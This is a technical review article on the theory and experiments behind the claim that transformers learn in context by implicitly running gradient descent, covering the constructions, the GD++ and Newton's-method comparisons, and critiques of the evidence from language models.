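# "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" and the evidence for mesa-optimization

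## In-context learning and how an attention layer can take a gradient step

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). The term spread with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and had it continue the text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on thousands of examples.

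It was unclear why this worked. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used a prompt that states that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, even though OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word of ordinary text, not to learn from examples. Ordinary text rarely looks like this prompt, since a biography usually goes on from a person's nationality to their occupation, not to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proposed that a model must infer what kind of document a text comes from to continue it well, and that it infers the task from the examples in a prompt in the same way. On this account, the model identifies a task it already knows. Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 does this or learns new tasks from scratch,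 and suspected that the answer varies by task. They thought that unscrambling words seemed to be learned from scratch, while translation must have been learned in training.

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, find in-context learning less mysterious. A model that predicts text word by word receives the correct word one step after each prediction, so every document is a series of predictions with feedback. Researchers used problems of this form to train networks to learn long before GPT-3. In 2001, one group had a recurrent network performing regression from examples in its input. This may explain why in-context learning appears, but it doesn't explain what computation the network performs when it happens.

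In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, first released in December 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) at ETH Zürich and Google proposed a concrete mechanism for in-context learning. They showed that a simplified attention layer can take a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input, and that small transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) learn to do this when trained on regression problems. They called such networks mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety for trained models that themselves run an optimizer, and conjectured that language models learn in context by similar means.

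That makes four claims, and they need different evidence:

1. Transformers can do this: some setting of the weights makes a transformer run gradient descent on its context.
2. Small transformers do it after training on regression problems.
3. Language models do it when they learn from a prompt.
4. Doing it is mesa-optimization in the sense that matters for safety.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) object to inferring the third claim from the first, which people do quite easily. The existence of suitable weights shows what the architecture can express, but it is little evidence of which weights training on text produces. A reader can at least check the first claim by hand.

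### One gradient step on a linear model

A linear model predicts an output y from an input x by multiplying: y = Wx. With one number in and one number out, W is a single number, a slope. In general x and y are lists of numbers and W is a matrix. Given N solved examples (x_i, y_i), the squared error measures how badly a particular W fits them:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wx_i − y_i‖²

Gradient descent lowers this error by moving W a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest, then repeating. One step changes W by

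ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wx_i − y_i)x_iᵀ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each example contributes its current error multiplied by its input. (The ᵀ lays the input on its side, so that a column times a row gives a matrix of the same shape as W.)

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow a doubling rule, so the right answer for a new input of 3 is 6. With W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, the model first predicts 0 for both examples. The errors are −2 and −4, and the step is 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1. This raises W to 1 and the prediction for the new input to 3, and the squared error on the examples falls from 5 to 1.25. A second step would add 0.5 to W, and a third would add 0.25.

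### Keys, queries, values and the softmax

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. In a language model each token stands for a word or a piece of one; in the regression experiments it holds numbers from the data. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies every token by three matrices, W_K, W_Q and W_V, to get a key, a query vector and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query vector with every key, which gives a score for each token in the context. It then adds up the values, weighted according to the scores, passes the sum through a fourth matrix P, and adds the result to the token. (The word "query" has a second use in this literature, for the new input whose output the model must predict. Below, "query" alone means that input.)

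Standard transformers run the scores through a softmax first. The softmax exponentiates them and divides by their total, so the weights come out positive and sum to one, and the layer returns an average of the values. Linear self-attention leaves this out and uses the raw scores as weights, which can then be negative or of any size. Dropping the softmax also permits a regrouping that the exponential blocks:

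Σ v_i (k_iᵀq) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

A linear attention layer compares the query vector q with each key k_i and adds up the values v_i, weighted by those comparisons. Building one matrix from the whole context and then multiplying q by it gives the same output, so the layer behaves as a linear model whose weights are computed from the context.

This idea is older than the transformer. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, described a network that learns to make rapid, context-dependent changes to the weights of a second network. These rapidly changing weights became known as fast weights, in contrast to the slow weights set by ordinary training. One update rule from that period added the product of a column vector and a row vector to the weights at each step. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed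 out that attention without the softmax does the same thing, with the value as the column and the key as the row. They thought of the matrix as a memory. In a memory, overlapping keys interfere with retrieval, which starts to go wrong once the associations outnumber the dimensions of the keys. For regression the overlap is useful, because a query of 3 can get an answer even though the only stored inputs are 1 and 2.

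The fast-weight matrix is Σ v_i k_iᵀ, and the gradient step is, up to a constant, Σ (Wx_i − y_i)x_iᵀ. The two sums are the same if the value v_i is the error on an example, Wx_i − y_i, and the key k_i is its input, x_i. Schlag and colleagues had come close to this by replacing the layer's update with the delta rule, an error-correcting update that amounts to a gradient step on one example at a time. Von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its target in the same token, which let plain linear attention take a gradient step over all the examples.

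### Proposition 1

One obstacle remains. Gradient descent changes W, but an attention layer changes only tokens, and no token holds W. The way round is to write the error after a step differently:

‖(W + ΔW)x_i − y_i‖² = ‖Wx_i − (y_i − ΔWx_i)‖²

The left side uses the updated weights with the original targets, while the right side keeps the old weights and subtracts ΔWx_i, the part that the step has explained, from each target. The errors are identical, so a network can take a gradient step by changing the targets, without storing the new weights. The small model that the network fits this way, called the inner model, is represented only by its effect on the targets.

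Proposition 1 of the paper states that one linear attention layer with a single head (one set of key, query and value matrices) can make this change to every token at once. Let each context token be the pair (x_i, y_i). In block form, with the upper row acting on the input slot, the lower row on the target slot, and I the identity, which leaves a vector as it is, the matrices are:

- W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0]. Keys and query vectors keep the input and blank out the target.
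- W_V = [0 0; W₀ −I]. The value is W₀x_i − y_i, the error of the starting model, in the target slot.
- P = (η/N) I. This supplies the learning rate and the division by the number of examples.

For a token with input x_j, the attention score against example i is the dot product of x_i and x_j. The layer therefore adds (η/N) Σ (W₀x_i − y_i)(x_iᵀx_j), which equals −ΔWx_j, to the target slot. The input slot is unchanged, and the target y_j becomes y_j − ΔWx_j, as required.

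The query has no target, so its token starts as (x, −W₀x), with the negative of the starting model's prediction in the target slot. The layer subtracts ΔWx from that slot too, leaving −(W₀ + ΔW)x, and multiplying by −1 gives the prediction after the gradient step. Storing the negative means the layer can apply the same update to the context tokens and the query. A transformer usually ends in a matrix that can do the final multiplication by −1.

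In the example, the query token is (3, 0). Its scores against the two context tokens are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, and the values in the target slots are −2 and −4. The layer adds 0.1 × (−2×3 − 4×6) = −3 to the query's target slot, and flipping the sign gives 3, the same prediction as the gradient step. The layer also changes the context tokens' targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors that remain when W is 1.

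A second layer with the same matrices can then take a second gradient step. Its values are the starting model's errors on the revised targets, which by the identity above equal the updated model's errors on the original targets. In the same way, K such layers can take K steps.

| Token | At the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
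| Second example | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Query | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −4.5) |
| Prediction for the query | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

The true answer is 6, and each further layer would halve the remaining gap.

### What the construction assumes

Everything above requires each token to hold both an input and its target. In text they are in separate tokens, as the names and nationalities are in the Marie Curie prompt. The paper's Proposition 3 handles this by adding an earlier attention layer that copies each target into its input's token.

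The construction also leaves out the query, which ordinary attention would include, when it computes keys and values. Von Oswald and colleagues call this a minor deviation that one can drop if W₀ is close to zero. That is right for a single layer, since the query's value is then zero and adds nothing to the sum. The exclusion matters more in a stack of layers. By the second layer, the query's target slot holds −3. If the layer counted the query as one more example, the prediction in the table would fall from 3 to 1.8 when it should rise to 4.5.

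The paper's only change to the attention formula itself is to remove the softmax. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a single head that reads the targets 2 and 4 can only return a value between them. For a query of 3 it gives about 3.9. For a query of −3 it gives about 2.1, where linear attention gives −3 and the right answer is −6. Rescaling by P cannot correct both softmax outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues observe that for a small score s, the exponential of s is close to 1 + s, so softmax attention is roughly linear attention plus an unwanted constant, which a second head can subtract. This approximation gets worse as the scores grow.

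Later theory suggests that the softmax is less of an obstacle, at least for long contexts. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, study tokens drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Exponential weights shift the mean of a Gaussian by an amount proportional to the query vector without changing its shape, so softmax attention is exactly linear when there are unlimited tokens centred on zero. They also bound the difference between a finite context and this limit, and show that the agreement lasts throughout training. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that in the long-context limit, under its assumptions, the output of one softmax head points in the same direction as one gradient step from zero, though its size can differ by a factor that depends on the query. These results don't cover prompts with only a dozen examples,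 or text, which is far from independent Gaussian draws. Boursier and Boyer also note that softmax attention performs markedly better than linear attention in practice, so the two can hardly be interchangeable everywhere.

Shen and colleagues raise two further objections to the matrices themselves. One is that more than 99.99% of the entries in W_K and W_Q would have to be zero at the width of Meta's language model LLaMA, and real models look nothing like that. This objection seems weaker than it sounds, because only the products of P with W_V and of W_K with W_Q matter, as von Oswald and colleagues say when they report that trained layers match the construction after rescaling. Applying the same rotation to W_K and W_Q leaves every attention score unchanged but removes many of the zeros.

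Their other objection is harder to answer. P contains η/N, where N is the number of examples in the context, but a fixed matrix cannot adjust to N. In most of the paper's experiments N is constant, so training can find a suitable value. If the context length varies, a fixed value gives the wrong step size. For example, if each of the two examples given to the layer above appears three times, true gradient descent still moves W to 1, because it averages over the examples. The layer instead sums over them with the same factor of 0.1, so its total is three times as large and it predicts 9.

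The step size has the same problem with scale. If we double the inputs and targets in the example, the context becomes (2, 4) and (4, 8). The rule is still doubling, but with η = 0.2 the step is now 0.1 × (4×2 + 8×4) = 4. This moves W from 0 to 4, which is as far from the true value of 2 as before. A second layer would move it back to 0. With even larger inputs, each layer would leave W further from 2 than the previous one did. Ordinary gradient descent fails in the same way, and von Oswald and colleagues find that its error rises steeply on inputs beyond the range for which they tuned η. A person running gradient descent can notice this and choose a smaller step, but in the construction the step size is part of the weights, so it is the same for every context.

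## The case that trained transformers run gradient descent

Proposition 1 shows only that weights implementing a gradient step exist. To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on regression problems. For each problem, they drew a new random linear rule (the teacher), 10 example inputs and a query. Each input was a list of 10 numbers between −1 and 1, and the targets were the teacher's exact outputs, with no noise added. The network was trained to minimize the squared error of its prediction of the teacher's output for the query. No problem was repeated, so memorizing answers would not help.

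Ten noiseless examples are enough to determine a rule with 10 coefficients exactly. One gradient step does far worse, since even at the best learning rate its squared error is about half that of guessing zero. So if a trained network has the same error as a gradient step here, it can't be because both are nearly perfect.

### A single layer

A single linear attention layer reached the same error as one gradient step that started from W = 0 and used a learning rate tuned over 10,000 problems. Von Oswald and colleagues then tested in four ways whether the layer and the gradient step were doing the same thing.

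"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" compared the trained layer with gradient descent on 10,000 further problems. It compared their predictions and their sensitivities, meaning how much a prediction changes when each number in the query changes. The layer's output is linear in the query, so its sensitivities are the coefficients of its inner model. Both the predictions and the inner models agreed almost perfectly.

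Two different procedures can still arrive at the same model, so the second test compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. After rescaling, the trained matrices resemble the constructed ones, and a layer that uses the average of the two sets of weights has the same error as a layer that uses either set.

Von Oswald and colleagues then tested the trained layer on inputs from a wider range than in training, where the fixed learning rate is too large. The layer's error rises along the same steep curve as the gradient step's error. This is better evidence than shared success would be, since an exact solver remains accurate on larger inputs. They also scaled up the teacher's coefficients, but that is a weaker test because any method whose predictions are proportional to the targets, including least squares, responds in the same way.

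Finally, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. The layer quickly diverged, and so did gradient descent. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, both lowered the error steadily for 50 steps.

Together these tests make a strong case that a single trained layer runs gradient descent, because they cover the weights as well as the outputs. The match depends on variety in the training problems. Layers trained repeatedly on the same 128 problems did not align with gradient descent, while those trained on more than about 2,000 aligned almost perfectly.

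### Deeper networks and GD++

Networks with several layers made smaller errors than plain gradient descent did with one step per layer, so they cannot be running plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the networks run a variant they named GD++.

Gradient descent is slow when the error surface is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress along the shallowest one slow. If X is the matrix with the context inputs as its columns, XXᵀ describes this steepness: it is large in directions where the inputs vary a lot. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also multiplies every input, including the query, by

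H(X) = I − γXXᵀ

where γ is a small number. In a direction with steepness λ, this shrinks the inputs by a factor of 1 − γλ, and the steepness becomes λ(1 − γλ)². Suppose that two directions have steepness 4 and 1. At the best learning rate, a gradient step leaves 60% of the gap to the right coefficients. With γ = 0.1 the two values become 1.44 and 0.81, and the next step leaves only 28%. The transformation needs no extra layer, because Proposition 1 leaves the input slot unused and the same attention head can update it.

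GD++ very closely matches the predictions of a network that applies one layer twice, as well as its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The trained weights can again be averaged with constructed ones. For a network with five different layers, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a learning rate and a γ for every layer, 10 numbers in all, after which the outputs of GD++ and the network agreed almost perfectly.

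An obvious objection is that "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" introduced GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to fit, and then gave it free parameters. There is a good answer for the repeated layer. The values of γ read directly off the trained weights were 0.179 for contexts of 10 examples, 0.099 for 25 and 0.029 for 100. These are close to the values that best even out the steepness according to a separate calculation, which nothing forced the trained weights to match.

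The objection is stronger against the five-layer result. Ten numbers are few compared with the network's more than a thousand weights, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the error for most random starts. The remaining evidence is mainly that the outputs agree. In networks with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues also clipped token values to between −10 and 10, for both the transformer and GD++. The clipping caps both errors on large inputs, so agreement far outside the training range is weaker evidence than it was for one layer.

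### Softmax, MLPs and separate tokens

The match gets weaker as the networks become more like standard transformers. One head of softmax attention could not match a gradient step. Adding a second head brought the match much closer, and the two heads learned nearly opposite values in the entries that should cancel, as the theory predicts. It was still difficult to get the layer's error as low as that of gradient descent. Layer normalization, which rescales each token before attention, also increased the error. Von Oswald and colleagues speculate that this added error is negligible in large networks, but they don't test this.

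A transformer also contains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that transform each token separately. With an MLP before the attention layer, gradient descent can fit a linear model to the transformed inputs, and so fit curves. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a network to continue sine waves from 10 points. It produced nearly the same curves as a control network whose attention layer they had fixed to perform gradient descent. However, they started both networks' MLPs from the same random weights, which may explain some of the similarity.

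The more important change was to put inputs and targets in separate tokens, as text does. A two-layer network then took about ten times as long to train and matched one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before the error dropped, the first layer's output at each token came to depend on the next token and no other. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the first layer learns token binding, copying each target into the same token as its input, and that the second layer takes the gradient step. The first layer needed the softmax for this, and they could not get the network to train with linear attention in both layers.

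Token binding is also the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that Olsson and colleagues found in language models in 2022. In an induction head, one layer copies information about each token into its neighbour. A later layer uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. For example, after a text has mentioned Marie Curie, a second "Marie" makes "Curie" a likely prediction. The gradient descent theory has the same first step, but its second step is a gradient step instead of a lookup.

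### From regression to next-token prediction

These networks learned regression because they trained on nothing else. Language models learn to predict the next token, so von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments with that objective in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They generated sequences by the rule s_{t+1} = Ws_t plus noise, where s_t is a list of numbers and W is a new random rotation for every sequence. Each pair of neighbours is an example of what W does, and a network can predict well only by estimating W from the pairs so far. For other sequences, they hid part of s_t from the network or used a non-linear rule.

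When von Oswald and colleagues supplied the neighbours already bound together, one linear layer again learned a nearly exact gradient step, along with a starting guess for W. In a linear network with six layers, the weight matrices fell into blocks that were roughly multiples of the identity, so 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 weights in each head with almost no loss. This gave them a compact and nearly complete description of what the network computes, but they found it difficult to interpret as gradient descent or any other optimization algorithm, which is awkward for the hypothesis.

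They turned instead to indirect evidence, based on an algorithm that a deep linear transformer could run. Its early layers improve an approximation to

(SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s_t

where the columns of S are the earlier observations and λ is now a constant that sets the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. This takes the idea of GD++ to its limit. Once the inverse has evened out the steepness completely, a single gradient step gives the least-squares answer, the W with the smallest squared error plus penalty.

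Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes to read two quantities from each layer, the next token and the transformed input in the formula above. Both became easier to read in deeper layers and with longer contexts, in the linear networks and in standard transformers with softmax and MLPs. As the context grew, the error of a 3-layer softmax transformer fell almost exactly as it did for 3 steps of the algorithm, and the error of a 7-layer transformer closely followed that of 7 steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to minimize its error rather than to match the transformer, so the main objection to GD++ does not apply here.

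Even so, matching loss curves cannot identify the algorithm, because different methods with the same average accuracy have the same curve. The probe for the next token would succeed on any network that builds up a good prediction layer by layer. The other probe is more specific, but it shows only that a quantity is present, not that later layers use it, and other least-squares solvers compute the same inverse. The evidence from averaging the weights is more convincing, but it exists only for the linear networks.

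The evidence against simple lookup is better. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced the softmax layers one at a time with linear layers trained to copy their outputs. When s_t had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the error. An induction head needs a sharply non-linear softmax to pick out the best match, so the later layers were probably not working as induction heads. They could not replace the first layer, which fits its role in token binding. That layer attended to the current and previous tokens, and when part of s_t was hidden, probes could recover the previous four tokens.

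### When training finds gradient descent

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) gives a theoretical explanation of the one-layer result. It proves that for Gaussian inputs that vary equally in every direction, a linear attention layer with the lowest possible training loss takes exactly one gradient step. The ideal prediction would require inverting a matrix built from the context, which one such layer cannot do, and a gradient step is the closest it can get. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model when a random neural network generates the targets.

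The proof makes the one-layer finding more secure, but it also shows that the layer takes a gradient step because its architecture permits nothing better. The finding is therefore weak evidence about networks that have alternatives. With unlimited examples, the average of x_i x_iᵀ is the same for every context, so training can store its inverse in the weights and the layer doesn't need to compute it. Boursier and Boyer prove that a softmax layer reaches the lowest possible error on Gaussian regression in this limit. A gradient step with the stored inverse then gives the same answer as a full least-squares solution, so tests on very long contexts can't distinguish the two methods.

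An optimum is only relevant if training reaches it. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that training reaches the optimum for one linear layer, given a particular kind of starting weights. Mahankali and colleagues describe a weaker result by Ahn and colleagues for deeper linear networks. A generalized form of GD++ is a critical point of the training loss, so training could stop there but isn't guaranteed to.

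The conditions are stricter for next-token prediction. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied noiseless sequences in which W rotates each coordinate separately. It proved that one linear layer learns a gradient step if the first token comes from a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian centred on zero. But with Gaussian first tokens, the learned step's prediction averages only a fifth of the true value, however long the context.

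The fixed step size is again the problem. In these sequences each coordinate keeps its initial size, and the right step for a coordinate of size x is proportional to 1/x². The layer has to use one step size for all of them, and because too large a step on a big coordinate causes a very large error, training settles on a small one. The layer predicts perfectly if every sequence starts with one non-zero coordinate of a fixed size. Zheng and colleagues prove that if every sequence starts with all ones, training does not end in plain gradient descent, and their simulations suggest that it ends in a version that rescales the gradient.

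The match with gradient descent also depends on the average of the teachers' coefficients. In the 2022 experiments that average was zero, which makes zero a sensible first guess. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent*, used a non-zero average and found that linear attention no longer matched one gradient step, even with several heads. They propose a layer with a trainable initial guess to close the gap.

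In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained one softmax attention layer to sort points on a sphere into five classes, given 100 labelled points in each context. Its predictions closely matched one step of kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product with a similarity score that falls off with distance. The effective step was smaller when many examples lay near the query. Some training runs instead produced a layer that attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels.

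One step of kernel gradient descent from zero predicts with a weighted sum of the examples' labels, in which closer examples count more. Statisticians have long used this method, which they call kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the two are equivalent for a single layer. Describing a single layer as doing "gradient descent" is therefore partly a choice of words. Only a network with several layers would have to correct its earlier errors, as gradient descent does. Dragutinović and colleagues studied a single layer.

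### Least squares and Newton's method

Larger networks are no longer limited to one gradient step per layer. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained a 16-layer softmax transformer on noiseless regression with eight coefficients. Its predictions agreed closely with ordinary least squares and much less well with one gradient step. Comparing it with a single step is a rather weak test of gradient descent, since 16 layers could take many steps, and enough steps lead to the least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues also found that the best-fitting method changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data, so a match at one size may not hold at another.

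A better test is how fast the prediction improves from layer to layer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the layers of a GPT-2-style transformer with gradient descent and with an iterative form of Newton's method. The Newton-type method approximates the inverse of S = XXᵀ by repeating

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k

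and multiplies the result by the sum of the examples' inputs times their targets to get the coefficients. In the doubling example from the previous section, each gradient step halves the gap to the right slope, leaving 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. From the same first point, Newton's method squares the remaining fraction each time and leaves 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256.

The transformer improved at the faster rate. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers matched hundreds of gradient steps. The transformer also performed well when the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent badly. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer performs one plain gradient step.

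Fu and colleagues' results don't establish that trained transformers run Newton's method either. They fitted a separate readout to each layer and compared its predictions with those of the algorithms, so their evidence has the same limits as the loss curves and probes. They also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method at about one iteration per layer, but the trained network went three times as fast, so it can't have learned exactly their construction. The linear-attention-only construction in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) needs two layers per iteration.

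The two readings are also closer than their names suggest. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the transformation in GD++ resembles the first terms of a series for a matrix inverse, and the algorithm in their 2023 paper approximates that inverse directly. Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges as fast as Newton's method. Fu and colleagues count this as support for their view. For deep networks, the evidence favours an iterative least-squares solver that corrects for uneven steepness. Whether that is still gradient descent depends on how broadly one defines the term.

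Work from 2026 has not settled which solver trained transformers implement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, treats in-context learning as algorithmic but holds that the training distribution shapes the algorithm. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) still analyses a single linear attention layer on regression, so it cannot show how a prediction improves from one layer to the next.

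## Whether language models learn from prompts this way

The experiments described so far used networks trained on regression problems or synthetic sequences. The boldest claim about real language models came from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in the same month as the first of those experiments. The paper argued that a prompted GPT model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt.

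Their argument starts from attention without the softmax. They split the prompt into the examples and the query's own tokens, and write the layer's output for a query vector q as

(W₀ + Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

Here W₀ is a matrix built from the query's tokens, and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples. A gradient step has the same form, so Dai and colleagues call the values v_i "meta-gradients" and treat the sum as an update to W₀.

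This is the fast-weight identity in different terms. Unlike Proposition 1, which requires each value to be the error on an example, it holds for any values, including those of a network with random weights, and it doesn't identify an error that the update would reduce. They also acknowledge that standard softmax attention may be more complicated. Their argument therefore depends on their experiments.

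### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. They prompted each model with up to 32 examples and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples, in the same order and for a single pass, changing only the key and value matrices. They then measured how each procedure changed the outputs of the attention layers and computed the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, compared with roughly 0 for random changes.

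These scores are low, since at a cosine of 0.2 only 4% of one change's squared length lies along the other. Random changes are also an easy baseline to beat. Prompting and fine-tuning both push a model towards answering with label words such as "Positive", which would create some similarity regardless of how prompting works.

Dai and colleagues also report that the prompted models were right on more than 85% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. This is partly because the prompted models were usually right anyway. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model, when prompted, was right on 92.7% of all reviews and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. On a harder version with five possible labels, the figures were 45.0% and 66.7%. That overlap is more than chance, though some cases may just be easy for both methods.

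Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the smaller model and found that the similarity score can make unrelated changes look similar. Dai and colleagues had scaled every layer output to length one before subtracting. Suppose the output without examples is z, and prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, each with three times the squared length of z. Both new outputs are then twice as long as z. After scaling, the two changes point along r − z and r′ − z. Because both include −z, their cosine is 0.25, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average in the repeated experiment fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

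They then ran the same test on untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt. On SST2, the first set of film reviews, the untrained model scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05. Over the five datasets in this comparison, both average about 0.09, so the similarity of layer outputs can't be evidence of a learned ability. A second measure, based on changes in attention scores, is higher for the trained model, at about 0.22 against 0.15, but most of that gap comes from one dataset.

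The structure of the network gives another reason to doubt that prompting imitates fine-tuning. Fine-tuning computes the error at the end of the network and sends it backwards, so the change to an early layer depends on every later layer. In a forward pass, an early layer's computation cannot depend on later layers. Deutch and colleagues designed a variant of fine-tuning without this mismatch, in which each layer is updated using only the error in its own prediction of the next word. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167, although it fell from 0.18 to 0.13 on AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The variant also makes larger updates, which may explain some of the gain. Other researchers have shown that a transformer could run the backward pass of a smaller transformer inside its own forward pass, but Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that real models do so.

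Von Oswald and colleagues had made a different claim, that the gradient descent acts on a small inner model and not on the transformer's own weights. The results of Deutch and colleagues count against implicit fine-tuning, but provide little evidence about whether language models fit an inner model to the prompt.

### Order sensitivity and the LLaMA experiments

Shen and colleagues argue against both versions. They point out that the regression networks were trained on exactly the kind of prompts they were tested on, while most of the text that language models train on is not lists of solved examples.

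The 2023 successor paper partly answers this. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only to continue synthetic sequences, then gave them regression problems with inputs and targets in alternating tokens. The error fell as the number of examples grew, after a brief initial rise that also occurs in language models. They trace the rise to token binding, which pairs each target with both its own input and the unrelated input that follows. Ordinary least squares shows the same rise when given these extra pairs, so the resemblance to language models is better evidence for token binding than for any particular optimizer. The regression problems also used the same kind of random rotation as the training sequences, so the change of task was much smaller than going from web text to a list of labelled news articles. Von Oswald and colleagues say the phenomenon needs more work outside controlled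 settings.

Shen and colleagues' second argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models often change their answers when someone reorders the examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models can't be learning from the prompt by gradient descent.

This doesn't rule out gradient descent on one example at a time, which does depend on order. Suppose the slope starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the examples are (1, 2) and (1, 4), which contradict each other. In that order, the slope moves to 1 and then to 2.5. In the reverse order, it moves to 2 and stays there. Deutch and colleagues make the same point and note that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned one example at a time. Shen and colleagues tested variants of one-example-at-a-time gradient descent on LLaMA-7B, using ten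 orderings of eight news examples. The prompted model's output probabilities still varied considerably more with the order than those of the fine-tuned models.

However, that comparison again used fine-tuning of the model itself. A language model reads from left to right, so each example can use only the examples before it. If several layers each take a gradient step under this restriction, the early examples are corrected using less data than the late ones, and the final prediction depends on the order. The 2023 paper notes that stacking the one-step construction in such a model gives a biased algorithm instead of ordinary gradient descent. We should therefore expect order sensitivity under the inner-model theory too, although nobody has shown that the theory predicts the right amount.

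Shen and colleagues also observe that the weights of GPT-J, an open language model, kept changing during part of its training when its ability to learn from prompts stayed nearly constant. They infer that no single setting of the weights can explain the ability. But a family of different settings would fit the construction, which is also the reply to their sparsity objection.

Their main experiment compared prompting with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B on four datasets: news topics, film reviews and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They used one to eight examples and three measures:

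- accuracy, counting the most probable word in the whole vocabulary as the answer
- how many of the ten most probable next words the two methods share
- how well the probabilities of those shared words agree.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three, and prompting was more accurate on most datasets. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model was right on 42% of the news articles and 49% of the film reviews. It needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

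This is good evidence that prompting LLaMA differs from fine-tuning it in the usual way, but much weaker evidence against gradient descent in general. The researchers fine-tuned for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which they acknowledge overfits, whereas a network taking one step per layer could take only a few dozen steps. Most pairs of fine-tuned models, compared across learning rates and stages of training, also shared few of their top words, so a low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning cannot show that prompting isn't gradient descent.

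Shen and colleagues tried to test the inner-model version by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer. They had to guess which weights to fine-tune because searching all possible subsets is infeasible. In Proposition 1, the changes to the inner model appear only in the targets, so the theory doesn't clearly predict that in-context learning would match fine-tuning some part of the stored weights. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

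### Mathematical equivalence and mechanism

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, at Google, found an equivalence that needs no approximation. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first operation multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output at the query when there is no context, and a + d its output when there is. With the context, the MLP computes W(a + d). It would get the same result from a alone if its weights changed by

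ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

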